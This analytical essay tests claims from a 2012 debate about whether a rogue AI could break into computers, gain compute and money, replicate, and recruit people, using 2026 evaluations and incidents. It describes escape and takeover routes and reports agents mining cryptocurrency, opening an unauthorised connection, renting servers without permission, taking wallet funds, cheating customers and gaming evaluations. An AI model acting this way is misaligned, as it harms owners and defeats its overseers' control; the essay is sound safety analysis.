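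Better evidence against the bet came out in October 2026. PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind some 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that two critical flaws had been in it for more than a decade, so they were there in 2022, although nobody knew how to use them. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), the flaws let an outsider run code on a server without logging in, which is the kind of attack asr expected to disappear.

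*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that people found one of these flaws before AI did, in an external audit in 2024, but the PHP developers knew of no way to take over a server with it. Every repair they considered risked breaking other software, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. Then AI companies reviewed the code in August 2026, and a security team called Calif used AI to help develop working exploits.

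The developers released fixes on October 21. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, and according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei 2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that limited access to their sites. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*). AI may have found it only shortly before they did, since Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) found successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys by October 26, but no wave of real break-ins. In December, Irei still asked whether the response had been an overreaction.

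The ten-year bet is *contradicted*, at least for web servers. Nobody has surveyed "most systems", and an ordinary phone or home computer is usually harder to reach from outside than a public server. But the general move to verified software that was supposed to make all of them safe had not happened by 2022 and has not happened since. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, according to the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. The longer deadline runs to 2027, so asr's claim that the window would close by then is only *weakened*, but industry would have to replace an enormous amount of software in a year for the claim to hold.

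### Finding flaws and using them

Someone can find a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, as the PHP audit illustrates, but an attacker needs both skills. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organizations instead of releasing it to everyone, so that they could repair their software first. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a model that autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

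Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about equal to it.

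Across 21 notable organizations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that increase may come from more searching rather than a better model. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and people who search much harder will find more, even with an older tool. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already scanned the code with other AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than its predecessors.

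Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer one mainly saved people time by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. The curl result also gives asr some support. Nobody has proved curl correct, but years of careful auditing had left one of the strongest models of the time with little to find.

Kruel's suggestion that an AI might be unable to acquire expertise in computer security is *contradicted*. Developers have since trained general-purpose models that became expert at it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them a year later.

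### Break-ins on simulated networks

AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete without help. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. Over a third of these times come from timing experts, and the rest are estimates. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a time horizon of 16 minutes.

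In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly 6 times a year. Results from METR, a nonprofit that tracks the same measure for software engineering in general, implied a similar pace. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

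AISI estimated long horizons from only six tasks, and it had few human timings for them. However, the earlier 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also capped the amount of text a model could process per task, which lowered the scores. It did not say whether the two newest models marked a faster trend or a one-time jump.

A real attack requires completing many such tasks in a row, on machines the attacker has never seen. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

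| Range | What the model faces | Result | What made it easier than a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network of about 20 machines, with a planted 32-step route | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 with a newer version | Access to the network given, no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms |
| Cooling Tower | A network that includes industrial control technology, also with a planted route | Mythos Preview: 0 of 10, then 3 of 10 with the newer version | The same |
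| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol: none | Nobody responding to the attack, some protections off, better starting access than intended |

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish its test The Last Ones. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, but AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI had deliberately put the weaknesses in the test, so asr could have answered that these were exactly the mistakes good engineers would remove.

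Zero Energy comes much closer to testing his argument. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, the NCSC helped review the design, and nobody deliberately left a way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results from December 1. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models received only a goal. They formed and tested hypotheses about the services they found, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range.

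The network was still easier to break into than a well-run real one. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security staff or AI system to respond to suspicious activity. AISI had switched off a set of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software had no updates from September 2026 onward. The goal was narrow, and the network had none of the cloud services that most organizations use. An unintended configuration error also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, though real networks contain configuration errors too.

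In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found models cheating in every one of its evaluations of hacking ability. All of its earlier scores may therefore be too high, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. But AISI expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide would have improved the Zero Energy results.

"Hardened" has no fixed meaning, which may explain why two assessments of GPT-6 Astra seem to disagree about hardened targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The same model broke into Zero Energy, a network that AISI called hardened, every time. Zero Energy had no response team, however,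 so it was presumably not "fully hardened" in Irregular's sense.

AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards disabled. The public versions refuse much of this work. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such safeguards do a lot to hinder criminals who use a model through a subscription, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals and run it without monitoring. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that gap lasted, models able to solve Zero Energy would be freely available in the first half of 2027. AISI warns that the past gap may not predict how quickly open models will match the most recent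 jumps in capability.

Nesov's estimate that an AI could break into enough machines to survive looks much more plausible now than it did in 2012. No one has publicly tested whether any model can compromise a well-protected network while competent defenders are working to remove it. AISI plans to add active defenses to its cyber ranges.

### Noisy attacks

Criminals and governments have begun using AI against real targets. In October 2026 attackers compromised the European Commission, reportedly with Artex, a framework that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the FBI has warned of both criminals and state-sponsored groups using Artex, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Because people chose the targets and started these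 attacks, the attacks are evidence of what the tools can do but not of what an AI would try by itself.

The NCSC's description of AI agents fits asr's account of attackers surprisingly well. Agents search a network quickly and exhaustively, making so much noise that defenders can easily detect them, though the agency added that future frameworks might put more effort into stealth. In Irregular's tests, models also improved much more at attacking than at staying hidden. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual tasks in exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evading detection, up from 51%.

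His claim that large-scale attacks are conspicuous is therefore *upheld so far*. The evidence is biased, because the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed. Detection alone also did not protect the victims of these noisy tools. An alarm helps only if someone reads it and acts in time, and someone who sees an AI agent at work still has to find out whether a person sent it. An AI acting for itself would also have more traffic to blend into as AI-run crime becomes common. Asr's opponent suggested this when he compared such an AI with ordinary malware.

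The weaknesses behind these break-ins were also much more ordinary than the flaws Mythos Preview found in operating systems. None of the weaknesses in the NCSC's cases was new, and the agency thought good basic practice would have prevented nearly all of them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed. Correct software would not have stopped that, because a program that admits anyone with a valid password is working as intended.

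### What a proof guarantees

The defense asr had in mind is formal verification. Testers run a program on some of its possible inputs and check the results. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, far too many to try, so an attacker may find a bad one that the testers missed. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must always or never do, and then a proof that the program obeys it. A computer checks every step of the proof. The proof shows that, if its assumptions hold, the program meets the specification for every input.

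In 2012 the leading example of verified software was seL4, a small operating system kernel that researchers had verified in 2009. They spent about 20 person-years on some 8,700 lines of code, or roughly 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines, would take about 70,000 person-years, and its developers change it every day. So asr was right that people could write verified software without superhuman skill, but the amount of work required kept it out of most products.

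The protection seems to work where people have paid for it. In 2015 DARPA, the American defense research agency, gave professional hackers access to one part of the computer on an uncrewed helicopter whose critical software ran on seL4. They could not reach the flight controls from there.

AI may now be making formal verification affordable. Omohundro, an early proponent of the instrumental-goals argument, considers formal proof the only practical way to secure infrastructure against AI attacks, and expects AI systems to do the laborious part. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude, in a project with a partner called Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found in them.

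A proof about one of these 123 programs can cover much less than the seL4 proof, which covers everything the kernel's C code does. For one of them, a library for RISC-V computer chips, the proof shows only that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided that they do one thing at a time. They might still give a wrong answer, and the proof does not cover larger inputs. But attackers often use memory errors to break into computers, so ruling them out in many programs with little effort could be more useful to most users than a complete proof of one small kernel.

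Every proof also depends on its assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked as documented and that the compiler translated the code faithfully. Software that uses cryptography also relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice. A verified program can implement an encryption or signature scheme perfectly and still offer no protection if the scheme is weak.

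Mythos Preview exposed a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Each bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery put no real system at risk.

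On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They had told the US government first, and they withheld their techniques and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. The British cyber agency judged the discovery valid and new, and also saw no immediate danger, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, December 2026). Outsiders cannot yet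 tell how serious the weaknesses are.

The principle that a correct program stays correct is nonetheless *upheld so far*. asr had limited it to "some set of correctness properties", and no AI is known to have broken a proved property while the proof's assumptions held. But the principle protects less than he hoped. A computer can routinely check whether a proof follows from its assumptions, but judging whether those assumptions are true can take the best mathematicians years. On HAWK, an AI saw something they had missed, so security does still depend partly on which side is smarter.

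His last claim was that defenders would have secure systems before AI became dangerous. The tools he hoped for now exist, but models that can break into a hardened network arrived at about the same time, and most of the world still runs unverified software. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more for now, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. The claim is *weakened*. Much depends on how quickly organizations replace their existing systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the cryptographic weaknesses first, do not expect to finish switching to the newer standards until the first half of 2027.

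## Whether an AI could get computing power and money

A captured computer is of little use to an AI if it is too weak to run the AI. In the 2012 thread, Kruel objected that his opponents treated the internet as a pool of computing power that an AI could simply absorb. He wrote that an AI "needs to acquire resources to acquire resources". If it can't capture many machines with its initial resources, it never gets the extra power that was supposed to make capturing them easy. He compared the AI to a hundred modern scientists and strategists sent back to conquer Rome. Even if each had a machine gun, they would run out of ammunition, and their modern knowledge wouldn't let them make more in time.

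### Kruel's conditions

Kruel listed what would have to be true for captured computers to help:

- The machines suit the AI's work.
- The work splits into parts that many machines can do at once.
- The AI can predict that the gain will be worth the effort and the risk of detection.
- It needs only a fraction of the machines' capacity, so that nobody notices a slowdown.
- Each gain helps it capture still more, without diminishing returns.

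One commenter thought Kruel was greatly overestimating the difficulty. The commenter argued that any program that had reached human level would already run in parallel, and that a slowdown would not have to reveal it, since criminals were already mining Bitcoin on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A miner can run at low priority so that it doesn't slow other programs, although the heat and the electricity bill may give it away. Kruel, who was working part-time as a gardener, answered that he could not judge such claims and that most of the experts he had asked did not share the worry.

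Asr doubted that 100 random machines on the internet would give even ten times the power of one, because home connections are slow and unreliable and learning algorithms must constantly combine results from different parts of their data. He also said he would be surprised if an effective AI could fit on a single machine. Viliam Bur, whose scenario had a human-level AI running on an ordinary PC, conceded in the same discussion that he would now bet against that assumption.

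Nesov thought a few hundred machines might be enough, and he expected this to become possible within a few decades at most. He suggested that the AI could earn money and rent computing power instead of hijacking machines. Someone else suggested that it could open free cloud accounts under many names, use them to make a little money, and pay for more.

### How much memory a model needs

To run a language model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, in fast memory. A model with one trillion parameters, roughly the size of several leading open-weight models, takes 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200, a common data-center accelerator, has 141 GB of memory, so the model needs eight of them, which leaves 128 GB for the text it is processing. The best gaming cards have 32 GB each. Engineers can compress the parameters to half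 a byte each, but this usually lowers the quality of the model's output somewhat.

| Parameters | Memory at one byte each | Memory at half a byte each | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 9 GB | 4.5 GB | A good laptop |
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | One high-end gaming card |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 61 GB | One data-center accelerator |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Eight accelerators, or four with compression |

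Most home computers can't run even the middle of this range. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described prototype malware that uses a language model on the victim's own machine to carry out its attack, so it needs no outside server. The prototype worked, with some help from its creator, but only on high-end machines such as his gaming desktop and on a new class of PCs with dedicated AI chips. For the strongest models, Kruel's doubt about suitable hardware is *upheld so far*.

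However, the hardware needed for any fixed level of ability keeps shrinking. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

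Models can become cheaper to run without needing less memory, though. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each word. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion, so it is nearly as cheap to run as a small model but still needs the memory of a large one. A hijacker who is short of memory gains less from this design than a company that pays for processor time.

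Demski said in his interview that massively superhuman intelligence would need massively more processing power than human-level intelligence. In the thread he added that he had not meant the extra power was unavailable. The falling cost of computing doesn't contradict him, because developers have used the savings to build stronger models, and the best model at any date still runs in a data center. But to survive on stolen machines, an AI would only need to be good enough at breaking into them, not the best model of its day. The skill required is fixed, so smaller models may reach it.

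### One model on many machines

Asr's point about learning algorithms was correct for the usual way of training, in which the accelerators in a data center exchange results after every step, over links far faster than home broadband. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of machines trains by itself for about 500 steps before the groups combine their results. A year later the startup Prime Intellect used a similar method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over ordinary internet connections on three continents.

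Each participant in that project ran a server with eight data-center accelerators, and up to 14 servers took part at once. INTELLECT-1 showed that training can work despite slow connections between sites, but it is not evidence that anyone could train a strong model on hijacked laptops.

An AI that has escaped with its parameters would need computing power only to run, not to train. Petals, a system from 2022, divides a model among volunteers' gaming graphics cards, each of which holds a few layers and passes its output to the next. It ran a 176-billion-parameter model at about one token (a word or part of a word) per second. That is tolerable for a short conversation, but an agent that writes 50,000 tokens during a job would need almost 14 hours. Whenever a volunteer switched off a computer, another computer would have to take over its layers.

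The scattered machines are more useful if each one runs a complete copy of a smaller model. The copies then only have to exchange short messages, and many jobs, such as searching a thousand networks for weaknesses, can be divided among them with no loss. Loup-vaillant suggested this in 2012, when he imagined the AI duplicating itself and giving each copy its own task. Asr's doubt about scattered machines is therefore *weakened*. He was right that they substitute poorly for a data center if the AI is one large program, but the AI could instead run as many small programs.

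### Copying itself

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to spread by itself. They cover obtaining the model's own parameters, getting computing power and money, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping access to it. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

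The leading models did best at the early stages of replication, getting computing power and money, and had more trouble installing themselves and staying installed. Kruel, by contrast, had expected an AI to get stuck for lack of resources. The tests were simplified versions of the real tasks, however, and AISI thought the models unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiments, tested the later stages in May 2026. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes how each model had to find a flaw in another computer, break in, transfer the files and start a working copy. The OpenAI and Anthropic models installed a Qwen model instead of themselves, because nobody outside those companies has their parameters.

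Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Among the models that copied themselves, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19%. The newer Qwen3.6-27B has less than a quarter of the parameters and runs on one high-end graphics processor, yet it succeeded in 33%. After a single prompt, it spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after three hops, while the last copy was still working.

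This counts strongly against asr's expectation that an effective AI would not fit on one machine. But the targets contained planted flaws, and the researchers told the models to replicate. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who thought the size of the files would limit such an attack. One copy involved a file of about 119 GB. Uploading it at 100 megabits per second takes more than two and a half hours, and uploading a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take 22 hours. A company that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing that much traffic. Jeff Watkins, one of the experts, said a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently spread this way because it needs too many resources.

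Anthropic then tested much cheaper hardware, including household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole sequence. Anthropic had simplified these tests, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that this included removing some security steps.

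Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A population of copies of such a model might take days to double, but at one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about a thousand in a month. The population would be hard to get rid of because there would be no central machine to switch off.

Kruel's condition about diminishing returns depends on how many working copies each copy makes before someone removes it. Suppose an attempt succeeds one time in three, as it did for Qwen3.6-27B. A copy that can attack four suitable machines makes 1.33 new copies on average, so the population grows. If defenders remove it after two attempts, it makes 0.67, and the population dies out. Growth also slows as easy targets run out or their owners repair them. Nobody has measured these numbers on real networks,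 or could do so safely. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) still classed a full escape as hypothetical, although AI agents had by then broken out of test environments and into other people's systems. Whether an AI could keep growing on captured machines is *untested*.

### The miner in the training run

Kruel's conditions about detection and slowdown also apply to an AI that uses machines it already has access to. The clearest case is in *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes training an agent called ROME on Alibaba's cloud. The team was called together early one morning because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had reported a burst of violations from the training servers. The traffic included probes of the internal network and what looked like cryptocurrency mining.

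The team at first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times in several runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The logs showed that the model had started the actions that caused the traffic. It had taken graphics processors meant for its own training and used them to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone bypass the firewall's protection against incoming traffic.

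None of the prompts asked for mining or for the connection, and the tasks didn't require them. ROME was being trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that lead to rewards. *Let It Flow* calls the behavior a side effect of this training, which explains when it arose but not why it took this form. A model trained on a great deal of code has seen mining programs, and ROME may have run one without any plan for the proceeds. The account doesn't mention any coins earned or any attempt to buy something. The incident is good evidence that an agent can divert computing power without instructions, but weak evidence that the agent wanted money.

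Kruel doubted that anyone could use captured machines without a noticeable slowdown, but ROME's mining was not discovered through a slowdown. The team writes that the first warning came from the firewall, not the training curves. A household with a hijacked television box lacks such professional security, and human criminals have been running miners on home computers since before the 2012 thread. Kruel's doubt is therefore *weakened*.

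### Earning money

An AI that can pay for computing power does not need a botnet or an unguarded server. Assuming each accelerator costs $3 an hour, a server with the eight needed to hold a trillion-parameter model costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. The server can handle many conversations at once, so if 50 copies of the model share it, each has to earn about $4,200 a year.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and at one point told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

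Newer models and better bookkeeping tools mostly ended the losses in a second phase later that year, when the project also expanded to New York and London. The shopkeeper was still gullible. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that a 1958 law forbids trading onion futures. *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked a similar machine in their newsroom into giving away its stock.

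Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation of the same kind of business. In its second version, a model starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. Opus 4.6 gained part of its lead dishonestly, for example by promising a customer a refund and not paying it. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are best read as a minimum. Even so, $8,000 would rent the eight accelerators for only two weeks, but would cover one copy's share of a server running many copies for almost two years.

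Freelance work pays better, but how well AI does it depends heavily on the trade. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test, from February 2025, used 1,488 real programming jobs for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did work worth about $400,000. The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, covers 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and product design. The best agent produced work that a client would accept in only 2.5% of them. Coding agents have become much better since both tests, and could now do a large share of the programming jobs. But the researchers gave the models their assignments, while a freelancer also has to find clients, win their trust, answer their complaints and get paid.

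Theft avoids some of these problems. In December 2025 Anthropic published simulated attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Among 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, two models each found two new flaws, which an attacker could have used to steal $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218. If that cost has since fallen 13-fold, in line with Epoch AI's general estimate, the search would now cost about $270. But owners and other attackers can run the same search, so the easy profits should disappear quickly.

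Kruel made a different objection about money. He accepted that an AI might steal from credit cards but thought it could not easily use the proceeds to build a large company under a false identity, because running a company takes knowledge of the world, dealings with real people and a lot of time. He could not imagine an AI creating a new Intel within a few years without its makers noticing. Loup-vaillant thought an AI could buy Intel within a year. The evidence clearly favors Kruel, since the businesses that AI has publicly run are small shops that rely on people's help, and his objection is *upheld so far*. It does not apply to Nesov's cheaper plan, in which the AI earns just enough to rent a few servers. The tests of shopkeeping, freelance work and theft make this plan look feasible, but no AI is known to have supported itself this way.

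### Proving who you are

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and an AI has no passport. Large cloud companies usually require at least a working payment card. AISI's RepliBench includes simplified versions of these checks. One task is to pass a financial service's "know your customer" procedure, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud provider. The high scores for obtaining money and computing power suggest that the simplified checks are not much of an obstacle, but they don't measure how often a model would get past a bank's fraud department.

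An agent may not have to pass a check if its user already has. In May 2026 someone gave an agent access to an Amazon cloud account and asked it to scan a hobbyists' computer network. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that the agent rented five large servers without asking, for a job that a machine costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Amazon later reduced the $6,531 bill to $1,894, and the owner asked the community for donations. Nothing suggests the agent wanted the machines for itself, but it obtained a good deal of computing power in a day because Amazon had checked who opened the account and not who was using it.

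Cryptocurrency wallets don't need a bank's approval either. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an incident on June 26 in which an internal OpenAI research model was updating a trading app. When it couldn't get free tokens to pay the fees on a test version of the Ethereum network, it used a wallet that already contained some, without permission. The tokens were worth almost nothing, but the model treated other people's money as a means of finishing its task, much as GPT-6 Astra treated other people's software in AISI's simulations.

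People are also deliberately giving AI agents more financial power. The UK AI Security Institute examined over 1,000 public tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let an agent carry out transactions rather than only read data.

Governments have so far tightened access to computing power mainly because of China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. To comply, a data center has to know who its large customers really are, which would also make it harder for an AI to rent thousands of chips through a shell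 company. An AI that rented eight chips through an American front man would probably not attract attention under this rule.

### Chip factories and everything behind them

All of these methods give an AI access to machines that people have built and keep running. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel argued that without advanced nanotechnology an AI could not make new computing hardware "without the whole economy of the world supporting it". It might buy shares in chip manufacturers and push them to produce more or better processors. It could not simply trick a few people into building a high-end factory, because such a factory depends on many other manufacturers.

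The chip industry fits this description well. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine contains more than 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of those chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. This took more than four years even though TSMC already knew how to build such a factory and had plenty of money and the support of the American government.

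Losing access to chips hurts even skilled organizations with money. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer use Nvidia chips overseas. A rogue AI cut off from new chips would face the same shortage without a government to help it. Kruel's claim that an AI would depend on the industrial economy is *upheld so far*.

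An AI's dependence on people rules out less than Kruel thought, though. He imagined an AI that has to deceive people into expanding its hardware, but companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers because they want more AI. An AI could benefit from this by being useful and waiting. It also wouldn't have to replace the economy to take control. A dictator can't run a power station or grow his own food, but he stays in power because the people who can do these things keep working for him. An AI in that position would have a strong reason to keep people alive and the factories open, at least until robots could do the work.

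How long that would take is disputed. If humans vanished and left behind one capable AI on a chip with a solar panel and two robots, the AI could collect more chips and panels from empty houses, since both can last for decades. It could then run more copies of itself and repair its robots with scavenged parts. It might eventually build a chip industry much simpler than ours, which has evolved to make chips cheaply in huge numbers. An AI that relied on the electricity grid would have far less time, because the grid would probably fail within days or weeks without its human operators. The timing depends on whether robots could maintain and build other robots without human help, which is untested.

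## Whether an AI could persuade and recruit people

Until robots can do its physical work, an AI needs people to help it. Kruel doubted that it could learn how to persuade them.

### Learning to deal with people

In the 2012 thread, Viliam Bur answered Kruel's comparison with Rome by saying he would instead send charismatic leaders to start a religion and diplomats to bribe important Romans. Kruel replied that this only replaced "technological magic" with "social magic". He thought that if programmers had to write an AI's social skills by hand, they would need millennia to make them good enough to take over the world. He also knew of no evidence that an AI could learn to speak in a nice voice or write convincing emails just by reading a few studies and watching YouTube videos.

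Kruel had explained in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* why he expected this kind of learning to be slow. If an adult's mind were copied into a computer and the copy wanted to become a pick-up artist, it would need at least an avatar and would have to wait for people to react to its attempts. A copied toddler would find this much harder, and an AI might lack even the abilities a toddler is born with. Kruel also expected people to get suspicious if an AI asked for help with anything as large as a chip factory.

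An AI that is good at persuasion could still fail to recruit anyone, because people may refuse a dangerous request however well it is phrased. Paying people well could also work, even if the AI isn't persuasive. Viliam Bur thought people were easier to fool than Kruel assumed, since many fall for crude email scams, and suggested an AI might need only one cooperative millionaire.

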